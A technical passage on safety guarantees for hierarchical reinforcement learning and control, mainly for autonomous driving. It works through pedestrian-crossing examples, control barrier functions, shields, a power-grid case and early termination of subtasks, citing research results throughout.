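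Perhaps the car should simply drive at another speed. The gap closes if Cross is safe from the stopping distance, which requires vT − 8.5 ≥ 0.5v + v²/10. Dividing by v gives

T ≥ 0.5 + v/10 + 8.5/v.

The second term grows with speed because a faster car takes longer to stop, while the third shrinks because a faster car clears the crossing sooner. Their sum is smallest at v = √85, about 9.2 m/s, where the right-hand side is about 2.34 seconds, so no constant speed closes the gap when T = 2 seconds. At 10 m/s, the gap closes when T ≥ 2.35 seconds.

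| Speed | Yield is safe from | Cross is safe up to (T = 2 s) | Length of gap | Smallest T with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.4 m | Nowhere before the line | 1.4 m | 4.95 s |
| 5 m/s | 5.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.70 s |
| 7.5 m/s | 9.4 m | 6.5 m | 2.9 m | 2.38 s |
| 10 m/s | 15.0 m | 11.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.35 s |
| 15 m/s | 30.0 m | 21.5 m | 8.5 m | 2.57 s |

Below 4.25 m/s, the car cannot clear the crossing in 2 seconds even if it starts at the line, so the gap is the whole stopping distance. The gap shrinks as the car slows down and reaches zero only when the car stops.

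The state now has to include T as well as d and v. If the car detects a pedestrian walking steadily towards the crossing, it can safely start Yield while still more than 15 metres away. The danger comes when T drops suddenly, for instance when somebody standing at the kerb steps off while the car is 13 metres from the line. To pass the 15-metre point safely at 10 m/s, the car must establish that nobody can reach its path within 2.35 seconds.

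Other subtasks could close the gap for T = 2. Braking at 7.7 m/s² would stop the car within 11.5 metres, the distance at which Cross becomes safe. A version of Cross that accelerates at about 3.1 m/s² after the half-second delay would clear the crossing from 15 metres away. But the car would leave the crossing at almost 15 m/s, so a pedestrian who arrived slightly early would be hit much harder. The braking subtask is the better addition if the road has enough grip.

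The gap also depends on which collisions count. Graubohm and colleagues base their speed rule on frontal collisions only, because a pedestrian can run into the side of a car even when it is stationary. If the example also counts only frontal collisions, only the front of the car has to clear the crossing in time. This reduces the 8.5 metres to 4, so Cross is safe from 16 metres for T = 2 and there is no gap. But a pedestrian can then walk into the side of a car moving at 10 m/s, which the original unsafe set forbids.

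### Inevitable collision states

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) named the states from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does. A car in the gap is not necessarily in such a state. At 13 metres with T = 2, it could still stop by braking at 6.25 m/s² if the road allows it. The four subtasks don't include braking this hard, so the state lies outside their safe starting set, but a designer can fix that by adding a subtask that does. No added subtask can save a car already in an inevitable collision state, so the only remedy is to change what led it there.

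*The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall, which cannot avoid a collision. The set of states in which a collision is inevitable grows sharply with speed. For the car in this section's example, doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s raises the stopping distance from 15 to 50 metres.

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) says that a robot deciding how to move should consider its own dynamics and the future motion of other objects, and should look ahead without a time limit. In the crossing example, D(v) accounts for the car's dynamics and T for the motion of other objects. Looking ahead without a time limit guards against the short-sighted plans that recursive feasibility rules out. In a static environment, Fraichard says, the robot need only look ahead as far as its stopping time, which is 2.5 seconds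 for the example car at 10 m/s.

He then checked the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair. Each method violated at least one criterion, for example by treating moving people as stationary. Yet the robots had worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that the people were avoiding the robots. If he is right, a trial of Cruise and Yield might be accident-free mainly because pedestrians avoided the car.

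In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision state has to stop and wait in too many situations when it is in a crowd. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if that probability is acceptably low.

### Pedestrians the car cannot see

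A car cannot measure T for a pedestrian behind a parked van. To keep the guarantee, the designer must assume the worst case, in which somebody is standing at the hidden point nearest the car's path and starts walking at once. If that point is 1 metre from the path and the person walks at 1.6 m/s, T is about 0.6 seconds. This is below 2.34 seconds, so there is a gap at every speed. The car must remain able to stop before the line until it can see more of the pavement.

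At 10 m/s, the car needs to see everyone who could reach its path within 2.35 seconds. For people walking at 1.6 m/s, this means a clear view of 3.8 metres on each side of the path. Standard tests use a child walking at 5 km/h, but Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. For a child running at 10 km/h, the car needs a clear view of about 6.5 metres on each side.

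Until it has that view, its speed limit comes from setting the stopping distance equal to d and solving for v:

v = √((0.5b)² + 2bd) − 0.5b.

Graubohm and colleagues derive the same formula for any reaction time. The example car may travel at 10 m/s when it is 15 metres from the line, 5 m/s at 5 metres and 1.5 m/s at 1 metre.

They tested the rule in simulation with their own values for braking and reaction time. On a 50 km/h road, a car passing 1 metre from a large parked recreational vehicle had to slow to less than 1 m/s for a short distance. In a narrow street with three such vehicles 32.5 centimetres from the car's side, the limit fell to 0.46 m/s and the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With black ice, slow reactions and pedestrians sprinting out from behind the vehicles, the trip took 76 seconds.

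These are deliberately difficult cases. A roof sensor can see over a low bonnet, and sensors at the front corners can see past a parked vehicle before the rest of the car reaches it. Leaving more room beside parked vehicles also reduces the need to slow down. Even so, the first two results do not rely on worst-case assumptions, and Graubohm and colleagues found the resulting driving extremely uncomfortable and likely to disrupt traffic unacceptably. Driving this way would still not prevent every collision, because a child on a bicycle can move faster than 1.6 m/s.

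Small differences in these assumptions can change whether a manoeuvre is judged safe. *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021) tested a car leaving a parking space with other vehicles blocking its view. With a time horizon of 2 seconds, the manoeuvre was "safe" if pedestrians moved at up to 1 m/s and "hazardous" if they could reach 1.5 m/s. With a horizon of 1 second, it was "safe" even at 2 m/s.

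A green light does not rule out a hidden pedestrian either. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) describes a car setting off on green while stopped vehicles in the next lanes hide a pedestrian who is still crossing. In a simulation in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a planner that did not account for hidden pedestrians returned to full speed and narrowly missed one. A more cautious approach slowed the car to about 2 m/s, but the lower speed also shortened its planning distance, so it could not find a path around the vehicle blocking its view.

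Existing rules do not settle what the worst-case T should be. An EU regulation from 2022 requires an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden area. The example car needs 13 metres to do this from 10 m/s, so it cannot comply if somebody steps out closer than that. Graubohm and colleagues also consider the requirement physically impossible to meet in some scenarios.

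Graubohm and colleagues also find a contradiction in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal rules for deciding when an automated car is to blame for a crash. The documentation calls it "too defensive" to slow down for everyone who might be hidden. But the rules clear the car of blame only if, among other conditions, its average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. To meet that condition, the car may have to travel at less than 10 km/h near parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions are acceptable. In the crossing example, whoever chooses the worst-case T makes that decision, because T determines which handovers count as safe.

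### Whether a stationary car counts as safe

Yield ends with the car at rest, and Wait keeps it there. The example treats this as safe because the unsafe set contains only collisions in which the car is moving. Robotics researchers call this passive safety. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) defines a state as passively safe if the vehicle can brake from it without colliding before it stops, though something may still hit the vehicle afterwards.

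This weaker standard is used because a robot with a limited view usually cannot guarantee anything stronger. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) treats every point on the edge of the robot's view as an object that may move in any direction up to a maximum speed. The area such an object might occupy grows until it covers everything, so no state is safe for ever. Passive safety requires a check only until the robot has stopped.

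Bouraine and colleagues prove that a robot using their navigation method can always brake safely if it starts at rest. At each step, the robot may take a new action only if it can still brake safely afterwards. Otherwise, it continues a braking manoeuvre it has already checked. Braking is therefore its fallback subtask, and the passively safe states correspond to W. If every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions.

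The safe distance increases if an obstacle may be approaching. Mitsch and colleagues add the furthest the obstacle could travel while the robot stops. Somebody walking along the road towards the example car at 1.6 m/s could cover 4 metres in the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop, so the car needs 19 metres instead of 15.

Passive safety does not consider whether the car stops in a sensible place. A car that starts Yield at 12 metres stops on the crossing after 2.5 seconds. If the pedestrian arrives after 3 seconds, the manoeuvre is passively safe, even though the car is blocking the way. Maček and colleagues give the more serious example of a vehicle that drives onto a railway track because it has time to stop there before the train arrives, even though the train may be unable to stop.

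They therefore define a stricter standard, passive friendly safety, which also gives other road users time to stop. Suppose drivers come round a bend at 20 m/s, take 1 second to react and brake at 5 m/s². They need 60 metres to stop, so a car should not choose to stop where they would first see it from 40 metres away. Wait's initiation set must exclude such places, and Yield must not end in them.

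Even a car stopped in a suitable place can be involved in a serious crash. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, sent to the US road-safety regulator about a collision in June 2026. One of its cars was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a fast-moving SUV hit it from behind, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. In another report reproduced by The Machine Record, from July 2026, a Waymo car in Miami Beach had slowed to a stop when another car making a U-turn struck a cyclist, whose bicycle then hit the Waymo. Both Waymo cars met the standard of passive safety at the moment of impact, but two people still went to hospital.

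Waiting also does not get the car across, and Cross as defined here cannot start from rest because it runs at constant speed. A version that accelerates at 2 m/s² would take about 3.4 seconds to clear the crossing from the line, including the half-second delay. If parked vehicles always hide a place from which somebody could reach the crossing in less time than that, the car can never safely start this version, so it stays in Wait.

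## Keeping every subtask inside one shared safe region

At the crossing, each subtask had its own safe starting distances, and the designer had to check that they were compatible. A simpler way to meet the handover condition is to pick one invariant set C that contains no unsafe state and put a filter between every subtask and the car's controls. If a subtask proposes an action that might take the car out of C, the filter changes it to one that is certain to keep the next state in C.

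### Why any subtask can follow any other

Suppose that the agent starts in C, that C and the unsafe set U do not overlap, and that in every state of C the filter can find an action that is certain to keep the agent in C. Then the agent never enters U. The proof is the earlier induction with time steps in place of subtasks, since each filtered action keeps the agent in C.

This proof does not depend on which subtask is running. C takes the place of W in the earlier theorem, and every state the agent can reach is in C, so a subtask may end in any of them and any other subtask may start there. The high-level policy can even interrupt a subtask halfway. The subtasks' policies can be untrained, so the guarantee covers learning as well as deployment. A lane change that starts from an odd position may fail to reach the next lane, but it will not cause a collision.

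The drawback is that the agent must stay in C all the time, whereas the theorem requires it to be in W only at handovers. The alternative is to give each subtask its own region and check that each one ends inside the next one's region, as Burridge and colleagues did for their juggling robot.

Both options also appear in research on switched systems, which jump between several modes of behaviour. A barrier function for such a system has low values at the starting states and high values at the unsafe ones. If its value never rises as the system runs, the system is safe. Anand, Jungers and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* that a single function for all modes has to meet restrictive conditions and may not exist even when the system is safe. Using several functions is more flexible but requires a condition at each switch. Anand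 and colleagues represent these conditions as a graph whose paths are the orders in which the modes can run. They prove that if the graph leaves out any finite order, some unsafe system will pass every check. A designer who gives subtasks separate regions therefore has to cover every order that the high-level policy might choose.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is in C. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the version described here in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). CBFs are attractive because the designer can prove C invariant without computing the reachable set, which is difficult.

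Take the car approaching the crossing, and assume for simplicity that its brakes act at once. At distance d from the line and speed v, let

h = d − v²/(2b),

where b = 5 m/s² is the hardest the car can brake. Then h is the distance the car would have to spare if it braked fully now, and h ≥ 0 means that it can still stop before the line.

The next step is to limit how fast h may fall. Writing ḣ for its rate of change, the condition is

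ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (In the general definition, any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.) If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Far from the edge of C, h may fall quickly, while at the edge it may not fall at all. Earlier work often required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout C, which Ames and colleagues consider too restrictive. In this example, it would make the car brake fully at any distance, because merely cruising uses up spare distance.

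The condition then becomes a limit on the car's acceleration a. Here ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), so the car must keep to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

For a car travelling at 10 m/s, with α = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the line | Distance to spare, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

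Cruise outputs an acceleration of zero, which the filter does not change until the car is 20 metres from the line, where braking starts. With α = 2, braking would start at 15 metres, and with α = 0.5, at 30 metres. At the edge of C, the filter requires braking at 5 m/s² whatever α is, and the car can brake that hard.

With several controls, such as steering and acceleration, many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter then picks the one closest to the proposal:

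minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh,

where u is the list of controls. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives this standard form for systems whose rate of change depends linearly on u. The condition is then linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every time step. With a single control, no optimization is necessary. According to *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), the answer is the smaller of the proposed input and the limit when, as here, a larger input makes h fall faster.

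Ames and colleagues also put the driver's goals into the quadratic program. In their adaptive cruise control example, the car tries to reach a set speed while keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The program enforces the distance as a hard constraint but treats the speed as a soft constraint, which it can relax for a penalty when the two conflict.

### When the filter has no solution

The crossing example works because h accounts for how hard the car can brake. Suppose the designer had instead defined h as d minus the distance the car covers in one second at its current speed. At 15 m/s and 15 metres from the line, h = 0, which counts as safe. To stop h falling, the car would have to brake at 15 m/s², three times harder than it can. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it will cross the line whatever the filter does. The set h ≥ 0 is therefore not invariant for this car, so h is not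 a valid control barrier function.

Constraints can also conflict. A vehicle ahead may require the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more, while a lorry close behind requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or less. The car can meet either requirement but not both. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that adding margins for error may make two compatible constraints incompatible.

Some proofs rule out these failures for particular systems. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that a filter can always keep several quantities between upper and lower limits, but only if the controls can take any value. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) allow for limited controls in linear systems. They compute in advance a region where the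 program has a solution, along with conditions under which it continues to have one.

Without such a proof, the designer has to assume that a solution exists. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) states this assumption in its guarantee and names limited controls as one reason it may fail. A common workaround is to add a slack variable, which lets the program break a constraint for a penalty. The program then always returns an action, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the action may not be safe. Another precaution is to keep an emergency braking subtask for when the constraints cannot all be met.

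### From separately constrained planners to filtered driving skills

An earlier driving system had constraints in every subtask but no shared invariant set. *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced H-CtRL, in which a learned high-level policy chooses every second among nine motion planners with different target speeds, from 0 to 9 m/s. The paper describes these planners as guaranteeing safety, yet H-CtRL collided in 10 of 100 simulated episodes at an intersection and 8 of 100 at a roundabout.

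The collisions could have come from the planners themselves as well as from bad handovers, because the planners were unsafe even on their own. The 3 m/s planner collided in 7% and 5% of episodes, and the 9 m/s planner in 59% and 47%. According to the paper, a planner with a high target speed sacrifices safety to maintain that speed. The other vehicles also replayed recorded journeys and could not react to the car, so some collisions may not have been its fault. H-CtRL completed 85% and 91% of trips within 50 seconds, compared with 24% and 17% for the 3 m/s planner, but it braked very hard when it detected an obstacle ahead.

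Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, in *HMARL-CBF*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, built barrier functions into the subtasks themselves. Their system controls many simulated vehicles at once, each with two levels. The upper level chooses among five skills:

- cruise at the current speed for a fixed distance;
- speed up by a set amount;
- slow down by a set amount;
- change to the lane on the left;
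- change to the lane on the right.

A skill has an initiation set, a policy, a reward for learning it, a list of safety constraints, and a set of end states that depends on where the skill started. It ends when the vehicle reaches one of those states or a time limit runs out. When a vehicle finishes a skill, it picks a new one while the others continue theirs. Training uses information from all the vehicles, but afterwards each vehicle acts on its own observations.

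The lower level solves a quadratic program at every step to choose steering and acceleration. The program's hard constraints keep the vehicle on the road, clear of tollbooths, and at a distance from other vehicles that grows with its speed. The skill's target speed or heading is a soft constraint. A neural network sets the program's parameters, including the counterpart of α and the size of the safety circle around each vehicle. Training adjusts this network by calculating how each parameter affects the program's solution. Training can therefore make a skill smoother or faster while the hard constraints still apply.

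The paper's safety theorem uses the shared-region argument. If the constraints hold at the start and every action satisfies the barrier conditions, the constraints hold at all later times, in training as well as in use. This relies on several assumptions:

- Each constraint holds when it first applies, for example when another vehicle comes within sensor range.
- The program has a solution at every step, despite the limits on braking and steering.
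- The vehicle moves as the model predicts. The filter uses a "bicycle model", which simplifies a car to two wheels, whereas the simulator uses a full physics engine.

The size of the learned safety circles can depend on the skill, so a vehicle that satisfies the old skill's constraints might violate the new skill's constraints when it switches. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the constraints hold at the start. If the circles can change, the skills no longer share a single safe region, and the designer still has to check the handovers.

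Ahmad and colleagues tested the system on five road layouts in the MetaDrive driving simulator. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination and fails if it crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time. A crashed vehicle stays in place for two seconds as an obstacle. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs with five test episodes each. CoPo and MFPO are methods for training many agents together without hard constraints, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO limit expected cost, as in a constrained MDP. The last column shows HMARL-CBF choosing among its filtered skills at random.

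| Layout and number of vehicles | HMARL-CBF | CoPo | MFPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | Random skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 15 | 99% | 48% | 43% | 34% | 32% | 94% |
| Intersection, 30 | 97% | 73% | 59% | 8% | 17% | 86% |
| Roundabout, 30 | 99% | 80% | 85% | 2% | 23% | 68% |
| Bottleneck, 25 | 99% | 75% | 48% | 6% | 16% | 65% |
| Tollgate, 40 | 99% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

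HMARL-CBF's success rate was close to 100% from the beginning of training, which is what we would expect if the filter rather than the learned policy prevents most crashes. It also needed only 300,000 training iterations, compared with a million for the main baselines. When Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the baselines' collision penalties by 5 and by 10 in the bottleneck, the baselines still did worse than HMARL-CBF, and none had a success rate above 75%.

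HMARL-CBF has one advantage in this comparison, because its filter has a model of the vehicle and the baselines do not. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the filtered skills with controllers that had no safety constraints, success fell to 14% at the intersection and zero everywhere else. Randomly switching off the road-boundary constraints half the time cut success in the bottleneck to 55%. A single-level policy with collision penalties never succeeded, but it lacked both the filter and the hierarchy, so this result does not show how much the hierarchy contributes.

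The random-skills test is the most direct test of the shared-region argument, which says that any order of subtasks should be safe. Success fell to 65% in the bottleneck, but this does not necessarily contradict the argument, because the success rate does not distinguish crashes from vehicles that ran out of time. Journeys were also slower. The paper measures speed as the average journey time divided by the success rate, and this figure rose from 241 to 923.

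A test with narrower lanes gives clearer evidence that the guarantee did not fully hold in the simulator. Reducing the lane width from 3.5 to 3.25 metres lowered success at the intersection from 97% to 90%. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, but others hit the road boundary, which the filter should have prevented. Other changes had less effect. Success was 94% with 40 vehicles at the intersection instead of 30, and skills trained at the intersection succeeded 96% of the time in both the merging and roundabout layouts.

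### Shields and the power grid

A control barrier function suits continuous controls such as steering. If the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, a shield can do the same job. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it only if it would break the rule. Ascari and colleagues shield whole subtasks rather than single actions.

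To keep the agent inside the shared region C, a shield should allow an action only if every state it might lead to is in C. Finding C takes the kind of repeated pruning described earlier. A shield that checks only one step ahead is much easier to build, but it can allow an action that leads to a state with no safe action left.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a one-step shield in Grid2Op, a simulator of electricity transmission. When a power line goes out of service, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and cause a blackout. At each step, the learned policy proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. This report treats each proposal as a subtask that lasts one step. The shield simulates the result and replaces the proposal with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

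Malik describes safety in this system as a "runtime invariant". This would require doing nothing to be safe whenever the proposed action is unsafe. But doing nothing may be unsafe after a line fails, because the remaining lines can overload unless somebody acts. Malik acknowledges that overloads can also develop with a delay and leaves longer simulations to future work.

In a stress test on a small grid, Malik forced a line out of service, ran each controller for up to 200 steps, and averaged the results over 20 episodes.

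| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single-level policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the single-level policy's survival time, but that policy's average peak loading was still above the limit. The system therefore did not always stay safe, whether the outage or the decision to do nothing caused the overload. The hierarchical policy did much better, and since the shield intervened only once every four episodes, most of that improvement probably came from the policy's own choices.

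Malik then ran the controllers on grids they had not trained on. On one, the hierarchical controller with its shield survived for 190 steps on average. On a large grid with 118 buses (the points where lines connect), every variant survived all 200 steps. Peak loading there was 87% for the hierarchical controller with its shield, 98% for the hierarchical controller without one, and 88% for the single-level policy without a shield. Malik concludes that neither hierarchy nor safety enforcement is enough alone, but the results on this grid do not support that conclusion. They do suggest that a shield can add a safety margin to a hierarchical controller.

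### Over-caution, models and stalling

A shared region can forbid a subtask that would be safe. At the crossing, the condition that the car can still stop before the line rules out ever driving over it, so Cross can never finish. To allow Cross, the designer needs a second region, in which the car will clear the crossing before the pedestrian arrives in T seconds:

h₂ = vT − d − 8.5 ≥ 0.

As T counts down, h₂ changes at the rate aT. It therefore stays the same at constant speed and falls if the car brakes. With instant brakes and T = 2, a car at 10 m/s is in the first region at 10 metres or more and in the second at 11.5 metres or less. It can pass safely from one to the other between those distances. (With the half-second delay from the earlier example, this overlap becomes a gap.)

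Near its edge, the first region requires braking, while the second requires keeping up speed, so a filter that enforced both conditions at once would soon have no solution. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead switches between filters for different regions and gives conditions under which the system stays in at least one of them. This permits more behaviour than a single region, but the designer again has to check what happens at each switch.

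Filters also need a model of how actions change the state, and errors in that model can remove the guarantee. An h calculated for a dry road is wrong on a slippery one, just as Yield's initiation set was. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of C. The designer can allow for this by keeping C further from the unsafe states, which makes the agent more cautious. Malik notes that a real power grid deployment would need either a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator or conservative approximations.

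The last drawback is that the agent can stall. If Cruise is set to end at a point beyond the stop line, the filter slows the car to a crawl as it nears the line, and the car never reaches that point. A time limit, as in HMARL-CBF, returns control to the high-level policy, but the car makes progress only if another subtask can move it on. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies related problems, including unwanted resting points and loops that the system repeats indefinitely. A robot heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar can get stuck at such a resting point, because the smallest correction that prevents a collision cancels its forward motion. To get round the pillar, it needs a subtask that proposes moving sideways.

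## Ending a subtask early when it becomes dangerous

An agent can end a dangerous subtask and return control to the high-level policy, rather than continue the subtask with a filter correcting its actions. The designer adds a safety test to the termination condition, so the subtask stops as soon as it is complete or the test fails. The same test usually restricts the initiation set too, so that the agent never starts a subtask it would have to abandon immediately.

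Adding the safety test also adds exit states. A lane change ordinarily ends with the car centred in a lane, but with the test it can also end wherever the test first fails, such as halfway across a lane marking. The handover condition then requires that some other subtask can continue safely from each of those places.

### Driving subtasks with a safety test

De Cooman and Suykens gave a simulated car on a three-lane motorway a set of driving subtasks that share one safety test. The test rests on a braking criterion for two vehicles, one following the other:

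min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b)) > Δx_safe.

Here Δx is the gap between the vehicles, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leader and the follower, b is the maximum braking deceleration of each vehicle, and Δx_safe is a minimum distance. The longer expression is the gap that would remain if both vehicles braked as hard as possible until they stopped. The gap must exceed the minimum distance both now and after such a stop.

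In the earlier motorway example, the car is travelling at 120 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 69.4 metres to stop and the lorry 30.9, so the gap must exceed 38.6 metres plus the minimum distance. A gap of 15 metres fails the criterion, even though the car could avoid the lorry by braking at 8 m/s² if the lorry kept its speed. The criterion is stricter because it allows for the lorry braking as hard as it can.

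The criterion has no term for reaction time. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, it requires only the minimum distance, whether they are going 30 km/h or 130 km/h. A car whose brakes take half a second to act covers 16.7 metres in that time at 120 km/h, so on a real road Δx_safe would have to include this distance. The criterion also uses the same braking deceleration for both vehicles. A car that can brake at only 6 m/s² needs another 23 metres to stop from 120 km/h.

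For each state, the criterion limits how far the car may change its speed and lateral position. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen developed limits of this kind earlier, for policies without subtasks, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In the newer system, each subtask has a target speed and position, and a target passes the safety test if it lies within the limits.

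| Subtask | What it does | Where it may start | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Slows down as fast as possible and holds its lateral position | Anywhere | After one time step |
| Maintain | Keeps its speed and lateral position | Where the present speed and position pass the test | After one time step |
| Speed up or slow down | Changes speed by a step of 2 m/s | Where the target passes the test | Within 0.01 m/s of the target, or when the target fails the test |
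| Change lane left or right | Steers to the nearest lane centre on that side, taking about 5 seconds for a full lane | At least 5 cm from that centre, at 3 m/s or more, where the target passes the test | Within 5 cm of the centre, below 3 m/s, or when the target fails the test |

If a lane change is unsafe in some state, that state is excluded from the lane change's initiation set and included in its termination set. The car runs the safety test on its current state at every time step to determine which subtasks may start and whether the current one must end, so nobody has to list the unsafe states in advance.

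De Cooman and Suykens describe Emergency as a fallback that moves the car towards the nearest safe region. It can start in any state, so the high-level policy always has a subtask to choose, but starting it when the car is already too close to the lorry does not prevent a collision.

The experiment used four kinds of agent, each trained ten times. The first had no subtasks and chose changes in speed and position directly, within the same limits as the others. The second chose one subtask at a time, the third chose a pair of subtasks (one for speed and one for steering), and the fourth, a hybrid, chose a steering subtask but set its speed freely. The hybrid agent earned the highest reward during training and varied least between runs. All the agents with subtasks consistently took about 5 seconds to change lanes, whereas the agent without them often changed lanes too abruptly.

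None of the agents crashed in training or evaluation. Training covered 12,000 episodes, 300 per run, of up to 5,000 steps each. The agent without subtasks had no termination conditions and also never crashed, so the limits on individual actions are enough to explain the absence of crashes. De Cooman and Suykens did not test early termination without those limits, so their experiment does not measure how much early termination adds to safety. The other vehicles also followed fixed, deterministic rules, which makes them easier to share a road with than human drivers.

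The trained agents chose the steering half of Emergency slightly more often than the designers intended. The reward did not penalize this choice, which normally has the same effect as Maintain because both hold the car's lateral position. Counting emergency activations would therefore overstate how often the car was in danger.

### Checking a lane change against frozen traffic

To test a target, De Cooman and Suykens imagine that the car jumps instantly to its target speed and position while the rest of the traffic stays the same. They apply the braking criterion to this imagined state and to the states in between. But a lane change takes about 5 seconds, and traffic moves a long way in that time.

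Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and wants to move left. In the left lane, another car is 80 metres behind and travelling at 40 m/s. With b = 8 m/s² and a minimum distance of 5 metres, the criterion requires a gap of at least 48.75 metres, so the lane change passes the test and begins. The gap then shrinks by 10 metres every second. After 3.1 seconds it falls below 48.75 metres, the test fails, and the lane change ends with the car between lanes. A test that used the gap predicted for 5 seconds later, which is 30 metres, would have ruled out the lane change at the start.

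The simplification can also forbid a safe lane change. A vehicle 4 metres ahead in the next lane rules out the change even if it is pulling away at 5 m/s and will be 10 metres ahead when the car reaches the lane marking.

Repeating the test at every step makes up for some of this. If the test runs ten times a second, the gap in the first example shrinks by only 1 metre between tests, so the car detects the problem almost as soon as the criterion fails, but by then it is already halfway into the other lane. De Cooman and Suykens suggest that a learned model of the traffic could supply better predictions.

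### Speed and steering subtasks that are safe only separately

When an agent runs a speed subtask and a steering subtask together, testing each one separately misses their combined effect. Each test compares the target speed with one interval and the target position with another. A speed subtask's targets are a new speed and the present position, while a lane change's targets are the present speed and a new position. The car will end up at the new speed in the new position, and neither test covers that combination.

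Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s with a clear lane ahead, and a vehicle in the left lane is 15 metres in front, moving at 28 m/s. With the same values as before, the criterion requires a gap of 12.25 metres to follow that vehicle at 30 m/s, so it allows the lane change. It also allows the car to speed up to 32 m/s, if the speed limit depends only on vehicles in the car's own lane. But if the car did both, it would need a gap of 20 metres.

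This combination would probably not cause a crash in the simulator, because the lane change's test uses the car's current speed. The test would fail once the car reached about 30.7 m/s, or sooner as the gap closed, and the lane change would end partway. Testing both targets together would have prevented the lane change from starting. The agent was changing its speed during about half of its lane-changing time, so the situation is common enough to matter. An agent that runs one subtask at a time avoids this problem by holding its speed constant while it changes lane.

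Running subtasks in pairs also complicates the handover. When the speed subtask ends during a lane change, the high-level policy picks a new speed subtask while the lane change continues. Whether a speed is safe then depends on where the steering subtask is taking the car. W therefore has to record the active steering subtask along with the state, as it did the stack in a deeper hierarchy.

### Ending a subtask when a risk score rises

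*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk score instead of a braking criterion. Its high-level policy picks a lane and a point along it, and the system draws a smooth path to that point. A learned lower-level policy then sets the steering and acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The high-level policy normally chooses again after 1 second.

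The score comes from an imaginary field around each nearby vehicle, which is strongest close to the vehicle. It averages the field along the planned path and gives more weight to the points nearest the car. Write K_high for the score when the high-level policy chooses a path, K_low for the score while the car follows it, and K_th for the threshold. The system also multiplies each score by a weight η, which grows during training so that the agent does not become too cautious early on. The current path ends if any of these holds:

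- the car has collided or left the road;
- the lower level has made its maximum number of decisions;
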